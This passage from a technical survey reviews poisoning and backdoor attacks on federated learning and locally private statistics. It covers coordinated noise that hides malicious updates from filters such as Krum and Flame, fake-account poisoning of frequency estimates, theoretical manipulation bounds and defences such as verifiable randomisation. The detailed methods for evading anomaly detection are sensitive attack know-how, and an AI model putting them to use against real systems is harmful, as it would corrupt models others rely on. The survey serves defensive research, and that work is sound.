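Giraldo and colleagues tested this on recorded traffic data from 27 sensor locations along a Californian motorway. The simulated attacker controlled 15 of them for two hours and tried to make free-flowing traffic look congested. The detector had a false-alarm rate of 2%, and the attack could raise the chance of an alarm by at most one percentage point. Without differential privacy, the attack added 2.37 vehicles per mile per lane to the estimated traffic density. With noise added to give ε = 0.4, it added 38.3, about 16 times as much, which was enough to make traffic look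 jammed.

They also designed a better detector, which compares how probable the readings are under normal noise and under the best hidden attack. It reduced the apparent jam to slight congestion but did not eliminate the error. They proved that, against this detector, no other attack within the same stealth limit does more damage. In a simulation of electricity pricing for 1,405 households, privacy noise likewise made the hidden attack more damaging, and the tailored detector recovered part of the loss.

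This detector is hard to apply to federated learning because the defender must know the normal distribution and which way the attacker wants to push a reading. In the example with batches of 20, a defender who knew both could limit an attacker to a shift of about 0.02 at γ = 0.1. A defender who compares pairs of updates can miss a signal of length 1, which is 45 times as large.

*DeSMP* (Hossain, Islam and colleagues, 2021) applied the shifted-noise attack to federated learning to reduce the model's overall accuracy. In its setting, the noise protects the aggregated model, and the attacker intercepts communications or acts as the server. This attacker has much more access than a malicious client, so the attack is weak evidence of what clients can do. *Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning* (Hossain, 2025) describes an adaptive version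 that evades anomaly detection and hinders convergence. *Adversarial Classification under Gaussian Mechanism* (2022) theoretically relates the attack to the sensitivity that sets the amount of noise.

### Malicious clients that add the noise and those that skip it

Li and colleagues studied the problem with record-level local privacy. Each honest client ran DP-SGD on its own data and sent the noisy result to a server that could inspect every update. Of the 120 clients, 30 took part in each round, and usually six of those were malicious. In the image tasks, the attackers added a white square to half of their training images and tried to make the model assign a label of their choice to any image with that square.

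The server used one of six filters. The version of Krum tested keeps several updates, as Multi-Krum does, and was given the true number of attackers.

| Defence | How it looks for malicious updates |
|---|---|
| Krum | Measures distances between updates and drops those farthest from the others |
| Flame | Groups updates by cosine, drops outliers, then clips the rest and adds a little noise |
| MESAS | Applies six statistical measures, including distance and cosine |
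| FreqFed | Converts updates to frequencies, as in sound analysis, and groups their main components |
| DeepSight | Compares how the clients' models behave, partly by running them on test inputs |
| FLShield | Asks other clients to test candidate models on their own data and vote |

The researchers first compared two simple attackers. One poisons its data but adds the same noise as an honest client, perhaps because it cannot change the privacy code on the device. The other sends its malicious update without adding noise.

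The next table gives results for MNIST at ε = 1, with half of each client's images drawn from one digit. The retention rates are the percentages of malicious and honest updates that the filter kept. Comparing them shows whether a low attack success rate comes from removing malicious updates or from discarding updates indiscriminately.

| Defence | Attack success, noise added | Kept: malicious / honest | Attack success, noise skipped | Kept: malicious / honest |
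|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | – | 99.7% | – |
| DeepSight | 84% | 100 / 100 | 13% | 4 / 100 |
| Flame | 65% | 41 / 56 | 13% | 2 / 66 |
| Krum | 42% | 41 / 56 | 99.98% | 98 / 42 |
| FreqFed | 61% | 42 / 56 | 99.98% | 97 / 42 |
| MESAS | 71% | 90 / 79 | 96% | 73 / 97 |
| FLShield | 91% | 38 / 37 | 48% | 37 / 37 |

Malicious clients that skipped the noise made their attack stronger, but defences often detected it. DeepSight removed 96% of the noise-free malicious updates and no honest ones. Flame removed 98% of the malicious updates but also a third of the honest ones.

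When the attackers added noise, DeepSight removed nothing, and Krum, Flame and FreqFed did little better than chance. Judging by the retention rates, Krum kept about 16 of the 30 updates, so a random choice would have kept 53% of both the malicious and the honest updates. Attack success fell under these three filters, but so did accuracy on ordinary digits, from 79% to between 55% and 65%. The filters may therefore have weakened the backdoor partly by making the whole model worse. FLShield's figures are even less informative because its accuracy was about 11%, close to guessing among ten digits.

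Pairwise measurements support the geometric explanation. Without privacy noise, pairs of malicious updates had high cosine similarity and short distances, while malicious–honest pairs were less similar and farther apart. When all clients added noise, cosine similarities clustered near zero for every kind of pair, and distances became large and overlapped across the kinds. When only honest clients added noise, malicious updates stayed closely aligned with one another.

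Krum kept almost all of the attackers' updates and discarded more than half of the honest ones, even though this tight alignment should have made the attackers easy to find. The squared distances between updates may explain this. For batches of 20, two honest updates are about 5,000 apart because both contain noise. An honest update and a noise-free malicious one are about 2,500 apart, and two similar malicious ones are almost 0 apart. Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and selects the updates with the lowest totals. With 30 clients, six of them attackers, it counts 22 neighbours, and the total is about 42,500 for a malicious update and 95,000 for an honest one.

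A filter could, in principle, turn this around and reject updates with too little noise, but attackers could respond by adding some.

If noise hides the attackers, they should be easier to find under a weaker privacy guarantee, which requires less noise. The results show this for attackers that added the required noise.

| ε | Attack success with no filter | Krum: success (kept malicious / honest) | Flame: success (kept malicious / honest) | FreqFed: success (kept malicious / honest) |
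|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 42% (41 / 56) | 65% (41 / 56) | 61% (42 / 56) |
| 5 | 97% | 77% (36 / 57) | 69% (37 / 59) | 12% (7 / 69) |
| 10 | 97% | 41% (23 / 60) | 13% (10 / 76) | 11% (6 / 77) |

Reducing the noise strengthens the backdoor but also helps the filters remove malicious updates. Under Krum, the attack's success rises and then falls as the noise decreases, because the stronger backdoor outweighs the better filtering only at first. This attacker can therefore be most dangerous at an intermediate level of privacy.

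Differences between honest clients' data also help hide the attackers. At ε = 5, Flame kept 2% of the malicious updates when all clients had the same mix of digits, but 37% when half of each client's images came from one digit.

### Attackers that coordinate their noise

In the stronger attack, which Li and colleagues call RING, malicious clients coordinate the noise they add. Each update looks like an ordinary private one, but the noise largely cancels when the server combines the updates. The server therefore receives most of the backdoor signal, which the noise would otherwise have weakened. The attackers do not need to know which filter the server uses.

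In the MNIST test at ε = 1, this attack succeeded at least 98.9% of the time against every filter. Krum and Flame increased the attackers' share of the average, because Krum kept 98% of the malicious updates but 42% of the honest ones, and Flame kept 94% of the malicious updates but 43% of the honest ones.

Across four datasets and six defences, the attack had an average success rate of 90.3%, compared with 57.5% for attackers that added ordinary noise and 51.9% for those that skipped the noise. The results behind the two lower averages varied widely. On MNIST at ε = 5, for instance, skipping the noise gave almost 100% success against Krum and FreqFed but only about 11% against DeepSight and Flame. A method that works against nearly all the defences is therefore very useful to an attacker that does not know which one the server uses.

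Of the four datasets, MNIST provides the clearest demonstration of a useful model that also contains a hidden backdoor, with about 90% accuracy at ε = 5. The main tests also used ε = 5 for tweets, but accuracy on this two-class task was between 53% and 67% under the coordinated attack, so some of those models were barely better than guessing. For the colour-photo collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the main tests used ε = 20 because stronger privacy left the models with too little accuracy. Even at ε = 20, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 27% in a test without a filter.

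A weak privacy guarantee, such as ε = 20, can still involve a lot of noise. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or about 417 per client, and the image network's file size of 44.8 MB implies about 11 million parameters. The noise multiplier for ε = 20 was 4.8. If a training step uses all of a client's images, as the privacy accounting assumes, the noise vector in that step is about 39 times as long as the clipping bound. This makes it less surprising that updates remained hard to compare at ε = 20 on this model, even though some filters could detect attackers at ε = 10 on MNIST.

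The coordinated attack failed against some filters when the noise was weak. On MNIST at ε = 10, Krum, Flame and FreqFed each kept less than 10% of the malicious updates and limited attack success to 11–14%, while accuracy remained above 90%. For a simple task, an operator might therefore be able to choose a commonly accepted privacy guarantee under which these filters still work. Attack success remained above 99% against DeepSight, MESAS and FLShield. On tweets, the attack still defeated all six filters at ε = 10.

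Tight clipping had a similar effect. When the clipping bound fell from 10 to 1 on MNIST, with ε fixed at 5, attack success dropped to 17–19% under the same three filters. This is probably because noise grows in proportion to the bound, while a gradient already shorter than the bound stays the same size, so a loose bound adds noise without letting through more signal. Tightening the bound made the attackers detectable again, but accuracy under these filters was only 59–67%, compared with 90–92% at the higher bound.

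The number of attackers in a round also matters. If only two coordinate, their noise vectors have to be exact opposites to cancel, and some filters detect this unusual pattern. With two attackers on MNIST, MESAS kept 5% of their updates and reduced attack success to 4%, although accuracy was only 53%. With four attackers, attack success was 93%. Attack success against Flame on tweets rose similarly, from 25% to 95%.

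Malicious clients coordinate less reliably when the server selects clients at random. When 5% of the 120 clients were malicious and the server chose 30 at random each round, about half the rounds included at least two malicious clients. In this setting, attack success on MNIST at ε = 1 was 38% without a filter. DeepSight reduced it to 28% and MESAS to 21%, but Flame raised it to 72%. When 20% of clients were malicious, nearly every round included at least two, and attack success exceeded 97% in every case tested.

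The attack's success also depends on the backdoor method. In a distributed backdoor attack, which splits the trigger among clients, coordinated noise had a success rate of only 33% on MNIST without a filter. With Krum as the filter, the rate rose to 89%, again because Krum kept almost all of the malicious updates and discarded most of the honest ones. With Neurotoxin, which puts the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change, the rate was at least 90% with or without a filter.

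### Possible countermeasures

Li and colleagues found that a server could not dependably defend itself by reversing the decisions of Krum, Flame and FreqFed, even though these defences often kept more malicious updates than honest ones. Whether they did so depended on how the clients' data differed. On tweets, for example, Flame favoured the attackers under one division of the data and caught them under another. A server cannot easily tell which case applies, because it does not see the data.

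In a test with four attackers, discarding some updates at random, which should disrupt the cancellation, reduced attack success only slightly and reduced ordinary accuracy more. The remaining malicious noise still partly cancelled, and the model lost useful honest updates.

Coordination takes time, so the server could also set a deadline for updates. For the CIFAR-10 network on a fast connection, the researchers estimated that a client needs 5.2 seconds to train and 0.72 seconds to communicate. A coordinating attacker needs about 0.74 seconds more. A six-second deadline would exclude only the attacker if all clients had identical hardware and connections. In a real system, it would also exclude honest clients with slow devices, and an attacker with a faster computer could still meet it.

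Additional noise at the server weakens the backdoor because the attackers cannot cancel it. In the strongest setting tested on MNIST, it reduced attack success from 99.9% to 42%, but accuracy fell from 88% to 11%, which is close to random guessing, so the lower attack success has no practical value. Unlike in a system where only a trusted server adds noise, honest updates are distorted by both the clients' noise and the server's, while the coordinated updates are distorted mainly by the server's.

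Stronger local privacy does not solve the problem either. At ε = 0.5, accuracy on MNIST under the coordinated attack was between 11% and 22%, depending on the filter, and attack success was still at least 91%.

A server can also combine updates with a robust rule, such as the coordinate-wise median, without deciding which clients are malicious. Noise may then make the rule suppress useful information from honest clients. Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*. Ten clients used DP-SGD to train a model to detect attacks on computer networks, and the server combined their updates with the median. At ε = 1, the model detected 52.5% of attacks of a rare type called Shellcode and 20% of an even rarer type called Worms. At ε = 3, it detected between 80% and 100% of Worms.

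The evidence for a conflict between noise and the median is weak. There were only five Worms examples, so a 20% detection rate means one was detected. Detection rates were also low when no client was malicious. The main experiments always used the median, so they do not show whether it made the effect of the noise worse. Tory and colleagues present the geometric explanation as a hypothesis.

Their study also shows that poor tuning can easily be mistaken for a fundamental conflict. With the same learning rate at every privacy level, the model's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.007 at ε = 1. A learning rate suited to the amount of noise raised it to 0.738. The score without privacy noise was 0.954, so noise still reduced it substantially after tuning.

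### When this form of concealment applies

Li and colleagues' results concern record-level privacy when clients add the noise themselves and the server can inspect each noisy update. The server is honest-but-curious, so it runs the filters correctly. The attack does not weaken the honest clients' privacy, because each still adds its own noise.

If a trusted server adds all the noise after aggregation, honest updates arrive without noise, so an attacker has none to imitate. Secure aggregation prevents the server from filtering individual updates, so attackers have no filter to evade and their backdoor signal remains in the sum.

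Li and colleagues did not test local privacy at the client level, where noise would probably hide malicious updates even better. With a million parameters, a clipping bound of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in each update would have length 1,000 instead of 50, and two updates with the same signal would have an expected cosine similarity of about 0.000001. With only a few dozen clients, noise of that length would probably also prevent the model from learning much.

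## Why can a few malicious clients do more damage under local privacy?

Under local privacy, the noise that clients add would increase an attacker's influence even if it didn't hide the attack. Each honest report contains only a weak trace of the client's data, so the server has to scale up the reports to get an accurate total. It scales up malicious reports by the same factor, even though malicious clients haven't randomised theirs.

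### Randomised response

Randomised response began as a survey method in the 1960s. Each client holds a 0 or a 1. It sends the true value with probability

p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1)

and the opposite value with probability q = 1 − p. The ratio p/q is e^ε, so the method satisfies ε-local privacy with δ = 0. At ε = 0.1, p is about 0.525, and a report is only slightly more informative than a coin toss.

If a share s of the clients hold a 1, the expected share of 1s among the reports is r = q + s(p − q). The server therefore estimates s as (r − q)/(p − q). At ε = 0.1, p − q is about 0.05, so dividing by it multiplies any change in r by about 20.

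Suppose that 10,000 clients all hold a 0, and that 100 of them are malicious and send a 1 without randomising. An honest client would have sent a 1 with probability q, so each malicious client adds 1 − q = p to the expected number of 1s. The estimated share rises by

(f/n) · p/(p − q) = (f/n) · e^ε/(e^ε − 1),

which is roughly f/(nε) when ε is small. The table gives this shift in percentage points, next to the shift that the same clients cause if they only pretend to hold a 1 and then randomise it correctly. The sampling error is the standard deviation that randomisation causes when everyone is honest.

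| Privacy | Shift, malicious clients send 1 | Shift, malicious clients randomise a false 1 | Sampling error, 10,000 clients | Sampling error, 1,000,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| ε = 3 | 1.05 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| ε = 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| ε = 0.1 | 10.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

With 10,000 clients, the attack is about as large as the sampling error. The ratio of the attack to the sampling error is (f/√n)·e^(ε/2), which is 1.65 at ε = 1 and 1.05 at ε = 0.1. Stronger privacy (a smaller ε) makes the attack much larger in absolute terms but slightly smaller relative to the sampling error.

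If the malicious share stays the same, adding clients reduces the sampling error but not the shift caused by the attack. With a million clients, 1% of them malicious, the sampling error at ε = 0.1 falls to 1 point while the shift remains 10.5 points. Strong local privacy gives accurate results only with a large population, where the attack is the main source of error.

### Limits that apply to every protocol

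A more robust estimator does not solve the problem. In the example at ε = 0.1, the 9,900 honest clients and 100 malicious ones together send about 4,803 ones on average. If all 10,000 clients were honest and 1,051 of them held a 1, they would also send about 4,803 on average. The server receives much the same bits in both cases, so no rule can reliably tell them apart.

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, turned this argument into a theorem. It covers every locally private protocol in which each client sends one message, because any private report about a single bit can be produced by processing the output of randomised response. For one-bit data, the worst-case error is at least of order

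(1/ε) · (1/√n + f/n).

When each client chooses among k possible answers, such as words in a dictionary, f malicious clients out of n can distort the estimated distribution by only about f/n if they lie about their answers but randomise them correctly. If they skip the randomisation and choose what to send, they can distort it by about (f/n)·√k/ε, ignoring a logarithmic factor. With 10,000 possible words and ε = 1, the second distortion is 100 times larger, so 1% of clients could make the whole estimate worthless, ignoring constant factors.

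Some protocols allow attackers to cause more error than this bound. In the simplest one, each client sends a randomised bit for every possible answer, and attackers can cause an error of order fk/(εn), which is another factor of √k larger. The most resistant protocols that Cheu and colleagues analysed generally use public random numbers to reduce each report to one bit, so a malicious client has little choice in what it sends.

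Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks*, gave the attacker more power. It reads every client's intended message before deciding which clients to corrupt and what they should send. Without privacy, the error in the estimated distribution is of order √(k/n) + f/n. With local privacy it is of order

k/(ε√n) + (√k/ε) · (f/n),

up to a logarithmic factor. Local privacy thus multiplies the attackers' term by √k/ε even against this stronger attacker, no more than in the weaker model.

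The same work found that amplification also occurs without any privacy noise. If each client may send only ℓ bits, the attackers' term grows by a factor of about √(k/2^ℓ), which is roughly 23 for one-bit messages about k = 1,024 possible answers. The underlying cause is therefore that each honest message reveals little about the client's data, whether because of noise or because the message is short.

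### Promoting a chosen answer

An attacker may want to promote one answer rather than spoil the whole estimate. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2019) studied fake accounts that do this, for example to make a phishing page look like a popular browser home page. Fake accounts are cheap. The paper cites underground-market prices of $0.03 to $0.50 for a phone-verified Google account.

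In the standard synthetic test used by Cao and colleagues, a million genuine users each held one of 1,024 items, fake accounts made up 5% of the total, and ε was 1. The target item's true share was 1%. Under optimised unary encoding, one of the protocols, each user sends a randomised yes-or-no bit for every item. By the paper's formulas, fake accounts that randomise a false answer raise the target's estimated share by about 5 percentage points. If they instead send the most harmful message, the estimate rises by 15.8 points, which is 82 times the standard deviation of the honest estimate.

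A second protocol extends randomised response to many items, and each client sends the name of one item. With 1,024 items, the same attack adds about 2,980 percentage points. A server would detect that a share of nearly 3,000% is impossible, and this protocol is meant for lists of about ten items at ε = 1. Still, the example shows how much a server may have to magnify reports to make them accurate on average.

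Cao and colleagues also tested two countermeasures at the server. The server can force the estimated shares to be non-negative and sum to 100%, and it can search for groups of reports that support the same items unusually often. When the attacker promoted ten items at once under optimised unary encoding, the search found almost all the fake accounts and removed nearly all of the gain. Under a protocol that compresses answers by hashing, the ten items still gained 43 points in total with both countermeasures in place. Google, Apple and Microsoft have collected statistics with local privacy, and *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes poisoning as an imminent threat to current implementations.

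### False data that pass through the randomiser

Local privacy amplifies the damage only if malicious clients control the messages they send. If they run a false 1 through the randomiser and send the result, they shift the estimate in the randomised-response table by 1 point at every ε, because the server's rescaling exactly offsets the randomisation on average. The gain from false answers is also independent of ε in the three protocols that Cao and colleagues analysed.

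Li, Berrett and Yu (2022), in *On robustness and local differential privacy*, proved that this separation holds more widely. In their model, some share of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution, but every client then runs the privacy mechanism correctly. They showed that the worst-case error is at least of the order of the error that privacy causes with clean data or the error that false data cause without privacy, whichever is larger. For estimating a mean, a median or a probability density, they found methods that match this bound up to a constant factor, so stronger privacy does not increase the damage from false data in these problems.

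The result does not make every private method robust. One general-purpose robust technique, which compares many candidate distributions, becomes exponentially harder under local privacy, so operators need a method suited to their problem.

Li, Berrett and Yu reach a different conclusion from Cheu and colleagues because they assume attackers who act at different points. An attacker who feeds false readings to an unmodified app can corrupt only the randomiser's input, while one who runs their own software can choose its output. Most work on malicious clients in federated learning assumes that they can send any vector, so the amplified bounds are the relevant ones.

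### From survey answers to model updates

Local privacy amplifies malicious clients' influence less when the server estimates an average gradient than when it collects long lists of answers. Cheu and colleagues found that, with a well-chosen protocol, the amplification for gradients of bounded length is about 1/ε, regardless of the number of parameters. This result covers a single exchange of messages. Training repeats the exchange many times, so it needs separate lower bounds.

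Many federated systems instead add Gaussian noise to each update and average the results. Amplification still occurs, even though the server doesn't rescale anything, because the server has to accept very long vectors. In the earlier example with a million parameters and batches of 20 records, an honest update combines a signal of length at most 1 with noise of length about 50. A malicious client can send a vector of length 50 pointing entirely in a harmful direction. Neither its length nor its distance from the honest updates would look unusual, and it would push the model up to 50 times as hard as an honest client can.

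Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, tested untargeted attacks on three training protocols. In LDPSGD, each client runs DP-SGD on its own records. PrivateFL works similarly but adds a preprocessing layer that stays on the client's device. LDP-FL randomises the parameters themselves. An honest parameter lies within a distance r of a centre c, and the client rounds it at random to one of the two values

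c ± r · (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

At ε = 0.75, these two values are 2.8r from the centre. Honest clients' values average out to the correct parameter, but a malicious client can always choose the value it prefers.

In the simpler attack, a malicious client reverses training to move its model towards higher error. In the stronger attack, it uses the total number of clients and the number of attackers to calculate the update that would bring the average to a chosen bad model. Each attack has a version that runs the privacy step and one that skips it.

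The main tests used plain averaging and 20 clients with similar data, two of them malicious. The table shows the share of test images that the final model misclassified. Random guessing among the ten classes would misclassify about 90%. The CIFAR-10 rows are for the larger of the two networks tested.

| Protocol and dataset | ε | No attack | Reversed training, with privacy step | Reversed training, without it | Chosen bad model, without privacy step |
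|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDPSGD, MNIST | 13 | 5.2% | 84.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| LDPSGD, Fashion-MNIST | 13 | 22.4% | 55.9% | 55.4% | 90.0% |
| LDPSGD, CIFAR-10 | 85 | 36.8% | 60.6% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| LDP-FL, MNIST | 0.75 | 11.3% | 64.1% | 88.3% | 87.2% |
| LDP-FL, Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 18.9% | 48.3% | 87.0% | 87.9% |
| LDP-FL, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 21.7% | 53.5% | 51.9% | 84.8% |

PrivateFL gave results close to those of LDPSGD. The ε values for LDP-FL are much lower than the others, but each covers the randomisation of only one parameter. An update contains many parameters, so the privacy guarantee for the whole update may be far weaker.

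Skipping the privacy step made reversed training more harmful in four of the six rows, as amplification would predict. But these figures do not measure amplification itself, because Wang and colleagues did not run the same attacks on a system without privacy noise, where a single attacker can also ruin a plain average. The versions with the privacy step also involve more than false input data, because the attack algorithm lets malicious clients train for a different number of passes from honest ones. In LDPSGD and PrivateFL, the stronger attack also rescales its update after adding the noise.

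The tests of robust aggregation are more informative. Multi-Krum was set to tolerate up to eight malicious clients out of 20, and the trimmed mean dropped the five largest and five smallest values. On Fashion-MNIST with three malicious clients, Multi-Krum stopped most of the standard attacks, and the error under LDPSGD stayed near 22% for three of the four and rose to 31% for the other. The trimmed mean did worse, with errors between 31% and 39%.

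Wang and colleagues then designed an attack for each rule, assuming that the attackers can intercept the honest clients' noisy updates. Against Multi-Krum, the attackers find the centre of the honest updates and move away from it in a harmful direction, but no farther than the nearest honest update. They all send the same vector, so their updates are close to one another. Against the trimmed mean, they keep every parameter within the range that the rule would not trim.

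With three malicious clients, this attack raised the error of LDPSGD and PrivateFL above 60% under Multi-Krum. With four, the error approached 80%. Under the trimmed mean, three malicious clients raised the error to as much as 90% on MNIST and more than 50% on Fashion-MNIST. LDP-FL with Multi-Krum was more robust on these two datasets, where attackers needed to control 20–25% of the clients to do serious damage, compared with only 5–10% on CIFAR-10.

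Privacy noise makes this kind of attack easier because it moves honest updates away from their common centre, and attackers can move theirs equally far, all in one direction. Consistent with this, attackers controlling only 5–10% of clients severely damaged LDPSGD and PrivateFL at ε = 0.75, even with robust aggregation. The noise also weakens the model on its own, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of the attack. LDP-FL, for example, trained normally at ε = 0.674 but failed to converge at 0.673.

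Differences between clients' data had a less consistent effect. Under Multi-Krum, larger differences made attacks easier, and two malicious clients could stop LDPSGD and PrivateFL from converging. But very large differences sometimes reduced the damage under the trimmed mean. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because the attackers' own data were so lopsided that the rule discarded more of their values.

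A failed training run is also harder to recover from under differential privacy, because the clients have already used up their privacy budget and cannot train again without exceeding it.

### Does proof of randomisation remove the amplification?

Cheu and colleagues recommended that systems enforce correct randomisation where manipulation is a concern. Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa developed an early method for the server to check that clients randomise correctly, in *Preventing Manipulation Attack in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism* (2021). The scheme in Bontekoe and colleagues' *Efficient verifiable differential privacy with input authenticity* (2025) takes less than two seconds on the client and 5–7 milliseconds per client on the server, but assumes that someone has already authenticated the raw data.

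A malicious client can still exploit a correctly randomised report by looking at the result and sending it only if it helps the attack. Sun, Imola and He (2026), in *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation*, call this selective dropout. The server cannot treat every missing report as an attack, because honest devices also lose their connections.

In the randomised-response example, the 100 malicious clients could claim to hold a 1, randomise it correctly, and report the result only if it is still a 1. At ε = 0.1, about 52 of them would report, raising the estimate by about 5.5 points. This is roughly half of the 10.5 points they could add by sending whatever they liked, but well above the 1 point they would add by lying about their bit and always reporting the randomised result. At ε = 1, selective dropout adds about 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 for sending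 whatever they liked. For a single bit, requiring clients to prove they randomised correctly therefore removes only part of the amplification.

Limiting malicious clients to selective dropout reduces the damage much more when there are many possible answers. Sun and colleagues studied RAPPOR, a protocol once used by Google that sends a randomised bit for every possible answer, and two more compact protocols, PI-RAPPOR (a compressed version of RAPPOR) and Hadamard Response. For all three, with k possible answers, arbitrary reports can add a total error of order fk/ε to the estimated counts, while selective dropout adds at most order f√k/ε.

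In a simulation with a million clients, 10% of them malicious, 4,095 possible answers and ε = 1, arbitrary reports made PI-RAPPOR's error about 122 times as large as with no attack, while selective dropout made it only 1.2 times as large. With the proofs, the average delay per client was less than half a second, including estimated network time.

The server could instead choose a protocol that gives attackers less freedom. In HST, one such protocol, each client receives a public random string and sends a single randomised bit from it. Without any proofs, the error in the same setting rose to 1.7 times its normal level when attackers sent arbitrary reports, and to 1.17 times when they dropped out selectively.

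If neither the protocol nor the clients' software can change, the server can still look for statistical anomalies. For Hadamard Response, Sun and colleagues capped how many times the same report could count. With 4,095 possible answers, this reduced the error to about 1.15 times its normal level, but it had no effect with three. The simulated attackers all sent the same report, which is the pattern a cap catches, and the proven guarantee against other attacks is weaker than with proofs of randomisation.

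Removing the amplification entirely requires hiding the randomised result from the client until the client has sent it. *Vεrity*, by Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, does this with encryption. For a count of single bits, the attackers' contribution to the error is then about f instead of f/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. However, the method is slow. Sun and colleagues cite about 24 minutes of computation on the client, and about the same on the server, for each one-bit report.

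For model updates with Gaussian noise, proof of randomisation alone could be enough in some settings. In the example with a million parameters, a client that had to clip its gradients and add genuine noise could send a harmful signal of length at most 1, instead of 50. The noise along any single direction would very rarely be strong enough to cancel that signal, so attackers would gain nothing by dropping out. However, the proof for each update would have to cover a million noise values and the gradient computation, whereas the fast proofs of Sun and colleagues cover a single survey answer.

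## How much accuracy must be given up for both guarantees when the server is not trusted?

The bounds for a single exchange of messages do not determine how much accuracy is lost in training, where some of the honest clients' noise averages out over many rounds. Early theory suggested that privacy noise and robust aggregation could hardly work together for large models. Later work found that the unavoidable extra loss of accuracy from combining them is small for most models, although common aggregation rules may lose far more. All of this work assumes an honest-but-curious server and record-level local privacy.

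### A condition that noise breaks

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, started from a standard test of whether a robust rule will move the model in roughly the right direction. A client computes its gradient from a random batch of b records, so an honest update is only an estimate of the true gradient. The test requires that

(typical distance of an honest update from the true gradient) / (length of the true gradient) ≤ k,

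where k depends on the rule, n and f. If the ratio is too large, attackers can hide among the scattered honest updates.

Privacy noise adds to the scatter. For an (ε, δ) guarantee in each round, the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 2C√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/(bε), and the whole noise vector is √d times as long. The true gradient is at most C long. Even if honest updates had no other randomness, the test would therefore require

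2√(2d ln(1.25/δ))/(bε) ≤ k.

The batch size must therefore grow in proportion to √d, where d is the number of model parameters, unless the malicious share shrinks. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 25.6 million parameters, and Guerraoui and colleagues conclude that it would need batches of more than 5,000 records. That figure is √d without the formula's constants. With f = 10 malicious clients out of n = 100, ε = 0.5 per round and δ = 10⁻⁶, the full formula requires about 34,000 records per batch for minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the n − f updates that lie closest together. The coordinate-wise median requires about a million.

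The researchers also tested a very small model, a 69-parameter phishing detector, with 5 of the 11 clients malicious. With batches of 10, the noise hampered training even without attacks. With batches of 50, the model tolerated either the noise or the attacks, but the two together clearly harmed it. With batches of 500, it trained as well with both as with neither. Combining the two protections thus took about ten times as many records per step as using one of them. More noise lowered accuracy only gradually, even though almost half the clients were malicious.

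### Why the condition was too strict

Passing the test guarantees that a rule is safe, but a rule may still work without passing it. Later the same year, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) showed that once clients add any noise, no rule can pass the test throughout training, however large the batches are. This is because the true gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches the best model, while the noise stays the same size.

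They therefore relaxed it to apply only while the true gradient is longer than some threshold η. Training still reaches a model whose gradient is about as short as η, and larger batches allow a smaller η. In experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a careful choice of batch size and aggregation rule gave reasonable accuracy with both protections.

The test also judges every round on its own, although clients can average their noise over time. Instead of its latest gradient, a client can send its momentum, a running average of its noisy gradients:

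new momentum = β · old momentum + (1 − β) · new noisy gradient.

With β = 0.99, the noise in the momentum eventually has a standard deviation about 14 times smaller than the noise in a single gradient. The honest vectors in each round are therefore less scattered, which makes malicious vectors harder to pass off as honest ones. Using momentum does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the gradients already contain noise. In a note added to the second 2021 paper, Guerraoui and colleagues call their original model of robustness "restrictive" and refer readers to a more general analysis.

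### A bound with three terms

*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) examines how well any algorithm could do. The server may query each client as often as it likes and base each query on earlier answers. Everything a client sends during training must, taken together, satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for each of its m records, so ε covers all rounds combined.

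Let ρ be the algorithm's error, meaning how far its expected loss on the honest clients' data may exceed the lowest possible loss. Up to constants and logarithms, ρ is at least

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G².

G measures heterogeneity. For any model, the mean squared distance of the honest clients' gradients from their average is at most G².

The d/(ε²nm²) term is the accuracy given up for privacy when every client is honest. It falls as more clients join, because their noise averages out, and it falls faster as each client brings more records. The (f/n)·G² term is the accuracy given up for robustness when nobody adds noise. The term between them is the interaction, the extra accuracy given up only when clients need privacy and some of them may be malicious.

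The theorem applies only to a simple loss, the squared distance between the model and each record, so learning amounts to estimating an average and ρ is a squared error. It also requires that fewer than half the clients are malicious, G is at least 1, δ is very small, and ε is at most 1/(4√(2n ln(m+1))). For 100 clients with 100,000 records each, that limit on ε is about 0.0052, far below the values practitioners use.

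The theorem's constants also limit its use. The theorem applies only to algorithms whose error is at most (f+1)/(100(n−f)), but the same paper proves that heterogeneity alone causes a larger error as soon as one client is malicious, so taken literally, no algorithm then qualifies. Allouah and colleagues explain that the limits on ε, δ and ρ come from an earlier result used in their proof, and that a different technique would remove them but give a slightly looser bound. The formula is therefore more useful for estimating how the loss of accuracy scales than for calculating exact values.

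### How the proof produces each term

The privacy term comes from the case where all n clients are honest and hold identical copies of one dataset. The server then queries the same records n times, with a privacy loss of ε each time. The standard rule for combining privacy losses gives a total of about ε√n, ignoring logarithms. By an earlier theorem for a single private dataset, the squared error is at least d/(ε_total²m²), and substituting ε√n for ε_total gives d/(ε²nm²). That theorem requires the total loss to stay below 1, which explains the strict limit on ε.

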